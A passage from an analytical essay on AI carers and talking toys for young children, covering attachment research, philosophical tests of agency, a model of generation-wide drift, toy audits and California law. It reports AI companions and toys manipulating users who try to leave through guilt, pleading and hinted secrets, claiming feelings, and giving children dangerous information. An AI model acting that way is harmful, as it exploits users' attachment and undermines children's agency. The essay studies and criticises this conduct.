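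The evidence on older children is less clear. In one study that Heikamp and colleagues describe, mothers of secure four-year-olds said their children followed rules better, but when left alone with tempting toys their mothers had told them not to touch, the secure children did only marginally better. Another study found no link between security at 14 months and rule-following at six. In Heikamp and colleagues' own study of 82 German children aged four to six, more secure children had better self-control, and children with better self-control followed rules better. Following a rule through self-control is different from deferring to a mother, even if the two look the same to her. Whether such deference would harm a child's agency is a separate question.

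### Respect and fear

Parents and teachers have authority over children as well as their affection, and a child might follow an AI because of its position in her home. *Preschoolers, but not yet toddlers, prefer to allocate epistemic trust to leaders* (Margoni, Nava and Surian, 2026) studied two sorts of power. In theAI-free experiment, 445 Italian children aged from one and a half to just over eleven watched cartoons about simple shapes. In one cartoon, three characters bowed to a leader and gave it their ball. In the other, a bully hit them with a stick and took the ball. The leader and the bully then pointed to different unfamiliar objects, and each called its own a "zaffo". Finally, the experimenter asked the child to hand over the zaffo.

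Excluding children who handed over a familiar cube instead, 65% of three- and four-year-olds chose the leader's object, as did 84% of nine- and ten-year-olds. When each year of age was analysed separately, the preference was statistically reliable from age four. Among one- and two-year-olds, 67% chose the bully's object, but the group was so small that this could be chance, and a separate test of where the toddlers looked found no preference.

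So from about four, children are more willing to learn from someone whom others respect than from someone whom others fear. That fits the view that a gentle AI would influence children more than a frightening one. But the leader's power came from respect, and nobody in the cartoon showed it affection. Margoni and colleagues also describe earlier work in which toddlers expected others to keep obeying a leader's order after the leader had left, but did not expect this for a bully or for a character who was merely friendly.

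If children see AI in the same way, a cuddly toy that is everybody's friend may have little authority, however much they like it, while a system their parents consult and obey might have much more. A boy who hears his mother ask the kitchen speaker whether he is well enough for nursery, and sees her do what it says, is watching something a bit like the bow. This extrapolates from cartoon shapes, and a child who watches strangers bow may react differently from one who lives with the leader. Still, it suggests that parents' deference to AI deserves as much study as children's love for it.

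### From love to deference

The experiments with mothers are the best evidence that love leads children to believe what they are told, and this evidence is strongest for claims the child can't check. Corriveau and colleagues expect the same pattern to extend to questions such as whether an unfamiliar person is kind or what a visit to the dentist will be like. Those questions are much closer to what a company or government might want to influence than the names of plumbing parts are. A child attached to an AI would plausibly trust its answers to them. It is less plausible that she would trust the AI over her parents, because every one of these experiments compared the mother with a stranger.

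There is less evidence that affection makes children obey. Studies have found that securely attached babies cooperate with their mothers, and that older children sometimes go along with robots they have no feelings about. None of these studies shows that a child's love for a machine leads her to do what it asks when she would otherwise refuse.

The picture test could be adapted fairly easily. Children who had owned a talking toy for several months would look at the blended pictures and hear their own toy name the animal. An identical toy that was new to them, or on other turns a parent, would then give a different name. If a child believed her own toy over the copy about the half-cow, half-horse, affection or familiarity would be part of the reason. It would be worrying if a child looked at a picture that was mostly bird, heard her father call it a bird, and agreed with the toy that it was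 a fish.

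## When does shaping a child's wants take away agency?

A child doesn't necessarily lose agency by agreeing with her toy that a bird is a fish, or by picking up her wants from other people. Nobody is born wanting to support Everton or to fast during Ramadan. If an AI carer's influence threatens a child's agency in a way that a parent's does not, there must be some more specific difference between the two kinds of influence.

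Mara and Ines are two invented girls. Mara grows up with her father, a gentle man who plays the cello and dislikes crowds. Ines's parents are mostly away, and a warm, patient AI carer brings her up. It plays cello music for her and keeps her company at home. At 20, both women play the cello, avoid parties, take no interest in politics and say they are happy. Philosophers have proposed at least four ways to judge whether an upbringing like Mara's or Ines's has wronged someone, and they don't all lead to the same conclusion.

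### An open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children hold some adult rights in trust, and he called these rights collectively the child's right to an open future. Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* repeats Feinberg's example of a two-month-old baby who cannot yet walk down a pavement. Cutting off her legs now would already violate her right to do so later. Feinberg thought that adults could also violate a child's future freedom of religion, for example, by closing off her options before she was old enough to choose.

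If the right covered every option an adult might want, parents would violate it constantly. Millum imagines a sect that admits only people baptised as infants. A father who turns down a free baptism has permanently closed that option to his daughter, yet he seems to have done nothing wrong. A right to a reasonable range of skills and options is more believable, and both Mara and Ines could have had such a range.

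Feinberg was less consistent about wants. He expected parents to pass on their own values by example and instruction, but he also wrote that a neutral state would ideally let "the largest and most random possible assortment of influences" work on a child. Mara's father exposed her mainly to one cellist, so he falls far short of that standard.

Millum thinks the right to an open future doesn't determine how far anyone may shape a child's wants. Feinberg derived that right from the rights of adults, and adults have no right that others leave their preferences alone. You may put a friend off whisky by explaining that it raises her risk of cancer, but not by hypnotising her without her consent. Millum therefore looks at the method of influence, and objects to parents who brainwash a child so thoroughly that she can't think for herself. If Ines's carer relied on example and honest explanation,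 it would have wronged her no more than Mara's father wronged Mara.

On Feinberg's view, the young women's contentment doesn't show that their futures were open. Ebels-Duggan points out in *Featured Philosop-her* that the Amish also hope their children will live by Amish values willingly, and Feinberg still thought those children's futures were not open, because they lacked other options.

A defender of AI care can reasonably reply that the carer could introduce Ines to more languages, trades and religions than any father knows. But hearing about parties would not prepare her well for going to one, and the carer's maker would decide which ways of life it described attractively.

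### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in 1983 to describe adaptive preferences, which people form, without noticing, because something is out of their reach. He thought they were a problem for anyone who judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox would seem to do him no harm, since he no longer wants them.

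Elster did not object to people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as a Stoic might. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never properly explained how they differ from the fox. Colburn's answer is that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, which works only while its explanation stays hidden from the person. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes were sour if he knew that he believed it only because he couldn't reach them. The difference can't simply be that the fox's change of mind was unconscious, because hunger and tiredness also produce wants without anyone's planning, and they don't threaten autonomy.

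Mara can say that she loves the cello because her father played it at bedtime, and go on loving it. Ines can do the same, though it was her carer who played it. Their dislike of parties might not survive knowing where it came from. If either of them was lonely as a child and decided that people were tiresome because she had no friends to invite, she was like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Ines's dislike might also have a commercial cause. Suppose the company had found that children who stayed at home used the carer more, and had trained it to praise quiet evenings. If Ines learned this, she would probably be less comfortable with her dislike of parties.

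A company could answer this objection by publishing what it trains the carer to encourage and explaining it to Ines when she is old enough. Few parents explain their own influence this way. But developers don't always know what habits a model has learned, so even an honest company might leave something out.

Elster's idea also fits young children badly because it starts with a want that the person then gives up, as the fox gave up on the grapes. A girl who has never had a friend may never have wanted one. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats the kind Elster describes as one narrow form of adaptation among several.

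The philosopher Martha Nussbaum uses a broader standard that doesn't depend on how a want arose. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy, and judges them against a list of central human capabilities, including being able to form relationships, reflect critically on one's own life and take part in politics. Nussbaum would not object if Ines could do all of these and still preferred the cello. But if Ines had never learned how to make a friend, her contentment would not excuse whoever had brought her up. A defender of AI care could accept this standard and promise to teach everything on the list, though a child probably can't learn friendship without other children.

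### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has revived a Roman idea of freedom, in which a slave was unfree even if his master was kind and let him do as he liked. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* explains why with the example of a doorkeeper. Suppose every door in front of you is open, but someone stands beside them who could shut any of them if he chose. You can go where you like only because he lets you. Pettit calls this domination, and both companies and individuals can dominate people. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) restates the view after a challenge from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, and again holds that any degree of domination makes a person less free.

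On Pettit's account, people can interfere with a choice by misrepresenting an option as well as by removing it. A company that could slant what Ines hears about parties would therefore have power over her choices even if it never did so. Pettit also holds that changing what you want doesn't free you, so a prisoner who learns to enjoy prison is still not free.

Parents also seem to fall short of this standard. Gheaus (2021), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, notes that they decide where a child lives and whom she sees, and can dismiss a nanny she loves. Young children cannot control the power that others hold over them, so Gheaus asks whether that power has to serve their interests, and much parental power does not. She thinks children need some of it anyway, because a family can't share a life unless the parents sometimes choose an outing they themselves would enjoy, and because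 constant monitoring would spoil the intimacy. She proposes giving every child several carers who cannot shut each other out, through compulsory early day care and a secular version of godparents.

That excuse for parents' power doesn't extend to the company behind Ines's carer, because the company doesn't share a life with her and the carer doesn't need a say in the Sunday outing. So an AI carer should have to meet a stricter standard than a father does. It may also be easier to hold to one, because inspectors could examine its instructions and approve its updates without intruding on a family's home. A defender could add that inspectors can't check a father's character this way. If the company could no longer change the carer at will, much of Pettit's objection would no longer apply, although someone would then need to oversee the inspectors.

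A defender can also use Gheaus's argument against parents. In Justice Everywhere's *A puzzle of liberal childrearing*, she complains that the present system locks children into relationships with a very few, usually similar adults, and so distributes influences among children arbitrarily. An AI could give Mara someone else to talk to. But Gheaus says that children need affectionate human beings "rather than robots", and a carer that Mara's father had bought and could switch off would hardly be independent of him.

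### Perpetual childhood

The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville travelled in the United States in the early 1830s and came to fear that democracies would produce guardians rather than tyrants. *Democracy in America* describes a power that is "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It supplies people's needs, arranges their pleasures and manages their main concerns, until they have little occasion to use their own will. Tocqueville writes that, unlike a parent's authority, which is meant to prepare a child for adulthood, this power tries to keep people in "perpetual childhood".

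Tocqueville thought it especially dangerous to take small decisions away from people. People are rarely made to obey in important matters, and only a few are affected, but interference in small matters happens every day and gradually leads people to give up exercising their will. He doubted that citizens who had lost the habit of running their own lives could choose good rulers every few years.

On this view, it matters whether Mara and Ines can manage without whoever gave them their love of the cello, but it hardly matters who that was. Mara's father does well if he lets her tune the instrument, catch the wrong bus and argue with him, but badly if he still packs her bag when she is 17. Ines's carer could do either. Torras wanted buyers to be able to tell robots that stimulate a child's best abilities from those that only create dependence, which is nearly the same distinction.

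The defender replies that many parents also find it hard to let go, and that engineers could build a carer that did less each year. Such a carer is technically possible, but the obstacle is the maker's interest in keeping its subscribers.

### Where the four tests disagree

Suppose that Ines's carer shows her many ways of life, tells her the truth and steadily makes itself unnecessary, but its maker could rewrite it overnight and never does. Feinberg, Elster and Tocqueville would find little to object to, but Pettit would object strongly to the maker's power. Now suppose that nobody can alter the carer, and it teaches her every skill she might need but also picks her clothes, settles her quarrels and plans her weekends. Her options are open, and no company has the power to close them. Pettit might still worry about the carer itself, if it had a will of its own and could overrule her. Tocqueville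 would object because she never overrules the carer, even if she could do so whenever she liked.

On each of the four tests, some parents fail or some machines pass. A strict religious father who raises a capable, independent farmer does well by Tocqueville's standard and badly by Feinberg's. The tests of Pettit and Tocqueville are the most useful for judging AI carers because they identify two separate dangers: that someone else can use the bond, and that the child never learns to do without it.

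### Early care and later independence

Tocqueville's concern is also the easiest to study, because psychologists have followed children for decades to see which kinds of care make them independent. In 1983 Alan Sroufe and colleagues reported on 40 preschoolers in Minnesota whom researchers had assessed in the Strange Situation as babies. Those who had been insecure, whether avoidant or ambivalent, depended more on their teachers than the secure children did. Babies who could rely on a carer had apparently become less dependent preschoolers, as one would expect from the idea of a secure base.

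In 2015 Annie Bindman, Eva Pomerantz and Glenn Roisman looked at 1,306 children from the large American study of day care. Children whose mothers had let them take the lead during their first three years had better self-control before they started school, and did better academically through high school, than those whose mothers had tended to take over. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for the mothers' warmth and education.

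Emily Loeb and colleagues followed 184 people from age 13 to 32. Those who said at 13 that their parents controlled them through guilt and similar pressure had less education by 32 and were less likely to be in a relationship. Guilt is also one of the tactics AI companions use on adults who try to leave.

These are correlations. Parents pass on genes as well as habits, and a hesitant child may provoke more control. Self-control and dependence on teachers also reflect only parts of agency, and none of these studies measured whether people could examine their own wants. All of the carers were human. Still, the findings fairly consistently link reliable care that leaves a child room to act with later independence. An AI carer that was always available but took over whenever the child struggled would provide the reliability but not the room to act.

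### Whether talking to AI changes what people want

Children's tastes are easy to influence, even without AI. In a 2007 experiment by Thomas Robinson and colleagues, 63 children aged three to five tasted pairs of identical foods, including carrots, with one in McDonald's packaging and the other in plain packaging. They tended to prefer the branded version, even of the carrots.

There is much less evidence about conversation with machines. Goren Gordon, Cynthia Breazeal and Susan Engel had children aged three to eight play with a robot that either acted curious or did not. Those who played with the curious robot behaved more curiously afterwards. If that change lasted, it would add to a child's agency. In a small 2018 study, Randi Williams and colleagues found that a talking toy could change children's judgements about moral transgressions but could not persuade them to disobey an instruction.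 Both experiments were brief, and neither studied a bond between child and machine or followed the children for years.

The larger experiments tested only adults. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that quietly favoured one side. Its suggestions shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later.

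Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran the biggest of these studies, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 19 language models. Talking with a model changed people's political opinions more than reading a written message did, and about 40% of the effect remained in a follow-up a month later. The training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual made it only slightly more persuasive.

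AI can shift adults' opinions in a single sitting, and part of the shift can last. But most of these systems were arguing a case. Mara's father never argued for the cello, and Ines's carer might not either. Nobody has tested how years of shared habits with an AI would affect a child's tastes, so it is hard to say whether its influence would be larger or much smaller than a parent's.

### A generation with the same carer

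Tocqueville observed that the Roman emperors had enormous power, yet their provinces kept very different customs. The emperors lacked the information and the administration to supervise everyone's daily life. An AI carer in millions of homes would remove that obstacle, and a small influence on each child could have a large combined effect.

A simple model shows why. Give each child a score for how far she leans one way or the other on some matter, such as how readily she trusts authority. Zero is the middle. Her score is

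(1 − w) × her family's influence + w × the AI model's influence

where w is the weight of the AI in her upbringing. Each family's influence is separate from every other family's, while one AI model is the same for every child. Both kinds of influence have a standard deviation of 1, which means that they typically fall about one unit from the middle.

If w is 0, the average score of a million children hardly varies. The standard deviation of an average of separate influences is 1 divided by the square root of their number, and the square root of a million is a thousand, so the average typically lands within about 0.001 of the middle. If w is 0.2, the families' part is smaller still, but the model adds 0.2 times its own leaning to every child's score. The standard deviation of the average becomes

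√(0.8² ÷ 1,000,000 + 0.2²) ≈ 0.2

or about 200 times as large.

Across a million families, some parents are too cautious and others too reckless, so their influences almost entirely cancel out. An AI carer that is slightly too cautious has the same bias in every home, so its influence adds up.

Parents would struggle to notice this influence. Suppose the model leans one unit towards trusting authority and has a weight of 0.2. Each child moves by 0.2 units, while children of the same generation still differ from one another by about 0.8. But a generation that would otherwise have split evenly on the matter now splits about 60 to 40. Even a weight of 0.05 would produce a split of 52 to 48, enough to decide many elections.

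The starting figure of 0.001 is much too low for any real generation, because families share schools, television, recessions and wars. If these shared influences already moved the average by about 0.2, an AI carer with a weight of 0.2 would raise the figure to about 0.26, a far smaller change than in the bare model. The AI would be one more shared influence, though an unusual one, because a company could alter it privately and in every home at once.

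There is some evidence from adults that a shared source makes people more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had 293 people write very short stories, some with ideas from an AI. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories also resembled one another more. Similarly, even if every child had an open future and could leave her carer, a generation could drift in a direction that no group of parents would have produced. The four tests apply to one upbringing at a time, so they would not detect this kind of change, which worries theorists of gradual disempowerment.

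Several things would make the drift smaller. The figures below start from a single model with a weight of 0.2 and change one assumption at a time.

| Change | How much the generation's average varies |
|---|---|
| None: one model for every child | 0.20 |
| Five unrelated models, each with a fifth of the children | 0.09 |
| Five models that mostly lean the same way (correlation 0.8) | 0.18 |
| Half of the variance in the AI's influence is particular to each child | 0.14 |
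| The AI's weight halves in adolescence | 0.10 |
| A quarter of teenagers turn the AI's influence upside down | 0.10 |

Competition helps much less if the competing models resemble each other. Personalisation helps only if it changes what the carer encourages. A carer that used each child's name and favourite animal to teach a million children the same lesson would not reduce the drift. A carer that adapted to each family's views would reduce it, but would make Mara even more like her father.

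A child's friends could weaken or strengthen an AI caregiver's influence. Friends who grew up without it would bring in other influences, but friends who had the same caregiver might repeat its opinions, so that the child heard them from people as well as from the AI.

Adolescence is probably the strongest check on a carer's influence. Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2009) compared the political attitudes of twins at different ages. Shared upbringing explained much of the difference between families during the teenage years, but far less once young adults had left home, when genetic differences began to show. If an AI carer's influence faded in the same way, a generation that leaned to one side at 15 might have largely lost that lean by 25. But the influence might not fade, because an AI carer, unlike the twins' parents, could stay with the child after they leave home.

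## Which design limits the evidence supports

Whether a child can stop using an AI caregiver, at bedtime or at 18, depends partly on its design. Its makers decide whether it says it loves her, how it responds when she wants to stop, how long it will talk, what it remembers and when it alerts an adult. They could limit any one of these features and still sell the product. The table grades the evidence on each feature by who took part in the best tests. "Young children" are those under eight, and "older users" are those eight or over.

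| Feature | Possible limit | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of love or friendship | The toy claims no feelings and says it is a machine | Tested only with older users |
| Appeals to stay | The toy answers a goodbye with a goodbye | Tested with young children in a video app, and with adults in AI chats |
| Simulated neediness | The toy never asks a child to stay for its own sake | Tested only with older users |
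| Constant availability | The toy stops at predictable times | Tested with young children, but on screens |
| Memory | Parents can see and delete what the toy remembers | Memory tested only with older users; the limit inferred |
| Handing a distressed child to an adult | The toy calls an adult and stays with the child | Inferred from theory |
| Endings and changes of character | The maker gives notice and changes the toy gradually | Effects of abrupt change studied only in older users |

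A design limit can be justified even when the evidence for it is graded low. If makers stopped toys from pleading with four-year-olds and the pleading turned out to be harmless, the children would have lost very little. Limits on warmth or memory need better evidence, because they might deprive a child of real comfort.

### What testers found in the toys

Common Sense Media tested the AI toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 with accounts set to ages 6 to 13, and judged 27% of their replies unsuitable for children, including some about drugs, self-harm and risky stunts. The adult testers raised sensitive subjects on purpose, so an ordinary child would probably hear a smaller share of unsuitable replies. In the organisation's survey, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys said the toy had said something inappropriate, but another 33% weren't sure. Common Sense Media's conclusion that parents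 miss a lot is plausible, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 27% is a share of replies and the 4% is a share of parents.

The consumer group PIRG tested AI toys in 2025 and again in 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider lists the four it tested in 2025 as the Grok rocket, the Kumma bear, Miko 3 and Robot MINI. FlowingData (2025) quotes PIRG's finding that two of the toys "at times discouraged us from leaving". In 2026, sexual talk and directions to dangerous items came from two of the seven toys tested, and Daily Voice reports that the filters on those two became less reliable as conversations went on. A plastic bunny made by Alilo failed for the second year. Kumma, which had also failed in 2025, now cut off inappropriate talk even in long conversations, so a maker can evidently fix a toy's worst replies within a year.

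These tests show what a toy will say to an adult posing as a child, but researchers have to study children to find out how the toy's design affects them.

### Claims of love, and telling a child it is a machine

Some AI toys claim to have feelings or to be a real friend. When a Common Sense Media tester told Miko 3 that she looked forward to their chats, it replied that the chats made it "so happy". Bondu answered a worry about overuse with "I'm real as your friend". Such claims could strengthen a child's bond with a toy by making it seem mutual, since a child who thinks her toy loves her may also think it will miss her. The best evidence comes from trials by Kirk and colleagues, in which adults showed growing signs of attachment to an AI that sought a relationship with them.

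The usual remedy is to tell children that the toy is a machine. *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, by Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues, describes an early attempt. In the summer of 2001, the researchers introduced 60 children to two robots at MIT. Cog had a humanoid upper body and copied arm movements, and Kismet was a head that made faces and babbled. The paper gives the children's ages as 8 to 13, though several of those it describes were between 5 and 7.

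Thirty of the children played with Cog and then had a lesson from Brian Scassellati, its chief developer. He showed them the computers that ran it and the monitors that displayed what it saw, and let them control its movements. Turkle and colleagues had expected this to change how alive Cog seemed, but it had "very little visible effect". Blair, a nine-year-old, said that Cog felt more alive once she had controlled it, and she thought that losing the use of an arm had hurt Cog's feelings. The researchers compare the lesson to telling a child that her best friend's mind consists of electrical impulses, which may be true but doesn't affect the friendship.

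The study was exploratory. Every child who met Cog got the explanation, so there was no comparison group, and each child visited only once. Some children also drew distinctions without help. A 13-year-old said a robot could be a friend "but not a good friend", because it didn't have strong emotions. Explaining a robot's cameras and motors also doesn't teach a child that the robot has no feelings.

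Later experiments tested more direct disclosures. In 2020 Caroline van Straten and colleagues had 144 children aged 8 and 9 meet a small humanoid robot and told some of them that it lacked human capacities such as emotion and self-awareness. Those children saw the robot as less humanlike and trusted it less, but felt just as close to it. In a second experiment, with 168 children aged 7 to 10, the researchers let some children know that a person was operating the robot. Those children saw it as less autonomous and less humanlike, but their trust and closeness did not change.

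Being honest about a toy probably won't stop a child from loving it, but it may make her slower to believe what it says. That matters more if the worry is that someone could use her love to influence her. The disclosure should therefore cover what the toy can't feel or know, and the toy shouldn't contradict it later by saying it missed her. It's uncertain whether a four-year-old would understand any of this, because the children in these two experiments were at least seven.

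### Goodbyes

A child who says goodbye tells the toy that she is about to leave, and a company that earns money from use has a reason to try to keep her there. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what companion apps do at that moment, starting with how often people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell. The share passed half in the longest conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to give an app this cue.

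The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times on each app, and two people classified the replies. On five of the apps, the share of manipulative replies averaged 37.4%, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, a fifth that the companion would suffer, and 13% that the user could not leave. These replies came after only four exchanges, so the apps seem to behave this way by default. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, which shows that a companion app can work without them.

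De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie gave one of six randomly chosen replies, and people could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra seconds | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, kind goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
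| It grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| It demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| The user is leaving already? | 43 | 1.0 |
| It needs the user and exists only for them | 42 | 0.9 |

Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra activity, and many people were being polite. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the person said again that they were leaving.

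People stayed the most extra time after a reply that hinted at a secret and the least after the neediest reply. In a further experiment, needy and coercive replies also did the most to make people feel manipulated and want to quit the app. A company acting only in its own interest might therefore drop the pleading but keep hinting at secrets. A ban on guilt-tripping alone would still allow those hints, while a rule that the toy must answer a goodbye with a goodbye would cover both tactics.

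The closest test with young children involved videos. In 2018 Alexis Hiniker and colleagues gave preschoolers in 24 homes a video player for three weeks. The children planned what they would watch. One version of the player let them decide whether to stick to the plan, one locked when the plan ended, and one automatically started another video. When another video started automatically, children watched longer and were less likely to stop by themselves, and their parents had to step in more often. The player didn't ask children to stay, as a talking toy might, so a toy's effect could be larger or smaller. But the experiment showed that a product can undermine a preschooler's decision to stop, which is a small loss of agency in the sense used here.

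### Simulated neediness

Children have been looking after needy machines since the Tamagotchi, and Turkle and colleagues think that accepting the carer's role creates the bond. They describe a robotic doll from about 2000 that kept acting upset until somebody soothed it or it fell asleep. They also quote a six-year-old who thought his Furby, a talking furry toy, might want arms so it could hug him.

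In an experiment reported in 2012 by Peter Kahn and colleagues, ninety children aged 9, 12 or 15 played with a humanoid robot for 15 minutes, until a researcher interrupted the robot's turn in a game and shut it in a closet over its objections. Most of the children later said that the robot had feelings, deserved fair treatment and should not suffer psychological harm. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the robot's protest contributed to those views.

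Jessie's needy message had a weak effect on adults who had used the companion for 15 minutes, and guilt didn't explain why any of them stayed. De Freitas predicts that such appeals will work better on people who are already attached to the companion. That is reasonable, and a child who has slept beside a toy for a year is closer to that case than these adults were, but the prediction still needs testing.

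The limit on neediness should apply only when a toy's supposed needs make it harder for a child to leave, or give her a responsibility that belongs to an adult. Banning all neediness would spoil a lot of good play, such as when a girl decides that her bear is hungry and feeds it plastic peas. She is in charge of that game and can stop when she likes.

### Availability and time limits

Common Sense Media criticises toys for being always available. When its tester asked Miko 3 whether they could talk all night, the toy answered, "Of course." De Freitas, however, lists consistent availability among the features designers should keep, because it supports secure attachment.

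The two views can be reconciled. A child can feel sure of a father who works all day, and a toy could be available in that sense without chatting at night. It would need to behave the same way every day. For example, it might say goodnight at seven and then respond only if the child is frightened or in pain, by calling a parent. The monthly cap on some toys works badly by this standard because the toy stops on a different day each month, depending on how much the child has used it.

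Evidence on young children suggests that how a session ends matters. In a diary study of 28 families with children aged one to five, Hiniker and colleagues found in 2016 that turning off a screen went better when the technology ended the activity than when a parent did. But in the later video experiment, the version that locked did not reduce viewing time or the need for parents to step in. A toy that finishes its story and says goodnight may therefore do better than one that shuts off abruptly after half an hour. PIRG's tests provide a separate reason to keep sessions short, because the filters on the two worst toys weakened as conversations went on.

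### Memory and personalisation

A toy that remembers a child can tailor how it comforts them, but it is also harder to replace. In a 2022 study by Mike Ligthart and colleagues, 46 children aged 8 to 10 each had five sessions with a robot over two months. Children stayed interested for longer and felt closer to the robot when it used what it remembered about them. This appears to be the effect that makers want and critics fear, though greater closeness could be good or bad for the child.

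It seems better to limit who controls an AI toy's memory than to make the toy forget everything. A toy that forgot everything would be worse at comforting, and a girl who is afraid of dogs shouldn't have to explain that every night. In Common Sense Media's survey, 42% of parents wanted AI toys to save no data, 27% were comfortable with saved data if they could view and delete it, and 19% accepted it only if it stayed on the device. Memory kept on the toy would also be harder for a company to mine for ways to keep the child talking.

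Parents would need a way to check such promises. Ropet, which makes a robotic pet, says its Minor Mode stops the toy from taking new photos. But Daily Voice reports that the pet unexpectedly took pictures of a PIRG researcher even in that mode.

### Handing a child to an adult

Shah and Murphy-Reuter, writing for Brookings in 2026, described a toy called Gremmy that asked a five-year-old to find its charger. He wasn't upset and nothing went wrong, but he went looking for electrical equipment by himself. Shah and Murphy-Reuter want makers to build in cues that send the child to a trusted adult at moments like this. For a flat battery, makers would need to change only one sentence, so that the toy tells the child to ask an adult for the charger.

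Distress is harder to handle. When a tester using an eight-year-old's account made a series of statements about self-harm, Bondu responded appropriately and flagged them for a parent. But it then gave information about hazardous household chemicals and kept the conversation going without flagging this exchange. Common Sense Media also found that supposedly real-time alerts arrived late, and that no alert or other safeguard covered signs of dependence. Miko 3 told one tester to check with a grown-up only because she had pressed the stop button during a nursery rhyme, and it then kept playing the song.

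The argument for having the toy hand a child over to a parent comes from attachment theory. A child whose toy calls her father can still learn that he comes when she needs him. The trial proposed earlier, in which only some families' toys call a parent, would test this directly.

False alarms could make a toy's distress alerts useless. Suppose a girl is really upset once a day but says "ow" or "help" 20 times a day in play, and the toy correctly recognises 90% of each kind. About two of its three daily alerts would be false, and many parents would soon turn them off. The toy also needs someone other than the parent to call, because sometimes a child is frightened of the parent.

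### When the service ends or changes

A company can take away a toy's character in a single update, as Replika did with its companions. De Freitas and his colleagues studied what users wrote after that change and after OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. Both changes upset people, but Replika's users sounded more bereaved. For both products, users who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show poor mental health and to long for the old version. These users were older, but children cried over Moxie's shutdown, which gives some reason to expect the same of younger users.

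De Freitas wants designers to avoid abrupt updates. For a toy, that could mean telling parents first, changing the character gradually and letting basic functions work without the company's servers. Advance notice would also make it harder for a company's owner to change what a toy encourages without parents noticing. The rule would need an exception for safety, because dangerous advice, such as how to light matches, should be removed immediately. FoloToy suspended sales of its AI toys after PIRG's 2025 tests, but a child who already had a Kumma bear needed the fix at once, even if it made the bear seem a little different.

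### Warmth and refusal

Strict limits could produce a toy that responds to affection with a disclaimer, as Gabbo did, which might upset a child. When Kismet and Cog failed to respond, children often decided the robots didn't like them. Jonathan, an eight-year-old whose older brothers beat him up, had told the researchers he wanted a robot friend to confide in. When Kismet went quiet, he concluded that it liked his brothers better. Another eight-year-old, Eugene, kept asking Kismet to say it loved him and looked close to tears when it stayed silent. When it then babbled something, he decided with obvious relief that it had said it loved him.

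PIRG advises that AI toys "should be neither designed nor marketed as emotional companions for children" (quoted in The National, 2025). Companies can stop calling their robots best friends, but Eugene grew attached to Kismet even though nobody had sold it to him as a friend and it couldn't hold a conversation. Some children will love a talking toy however it is marketed, so its makers still have to decide how it should answer them.

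In Sroufe's study, babies who could count on a carer became more independent preschoolers, so warmth itself may not make a child dependent. If the same were true of machines, a reliably kind toy would do less harm than one that was kind until the child tried to leave. Kirk's trials suggest the opposite, but they tested machines that sought a relationship, which involves more than being kind, so they don't show what kindness alone would do.

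On this evidence, the best design probably keeps the kind tone and removes the claims to feelings and the tricks that delay a child's leaving. If a child says "I love you", the toy could say that this is a lovely thing to hear, that it is a toy and can't love people, and that her dad would like to hear it too. Van Straten's results suggest that such honesty needn't make an eight-year-old feel less close to the toy. If she is frightened, the toy could call an adult first and talk to her calmly until the adult comes. If nobody can come quickly, perhaps because her mother is at work and the babysitter is asleep, the toy should keep comforting her and trying to wake the babysitter, even if that makes her a little fonder of it.

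## What laws allow and forbid, and what the evidence would justify

On 10 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that bans toys with companion chatbots until 2031 and another that limits what such chatbots may say to children. Shops in the state could still sell the toys for Christmas 2026, but probably not for Christmas 2027. China's national rules on emotional AI services had taken effect in July. The European Union bans AI that exploits children's vulnerability and has passed a toy law that does not apply until 2030. The US Congress has several bills before it but has not agreed on any.

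### California's three laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), signed in October, covers AI systems that hold human-like conversations, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across conversations. This includes talking bears and household robots as well as apps, but not smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir the user's emotions. An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexual images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. None of these duties addresses the child's relationship with the chatbot, even though the law defines chatbots partly by their ability to sustain one. A reminder every three hours does little for a four-year-old who talks to her bear for half an hour at bedtime.

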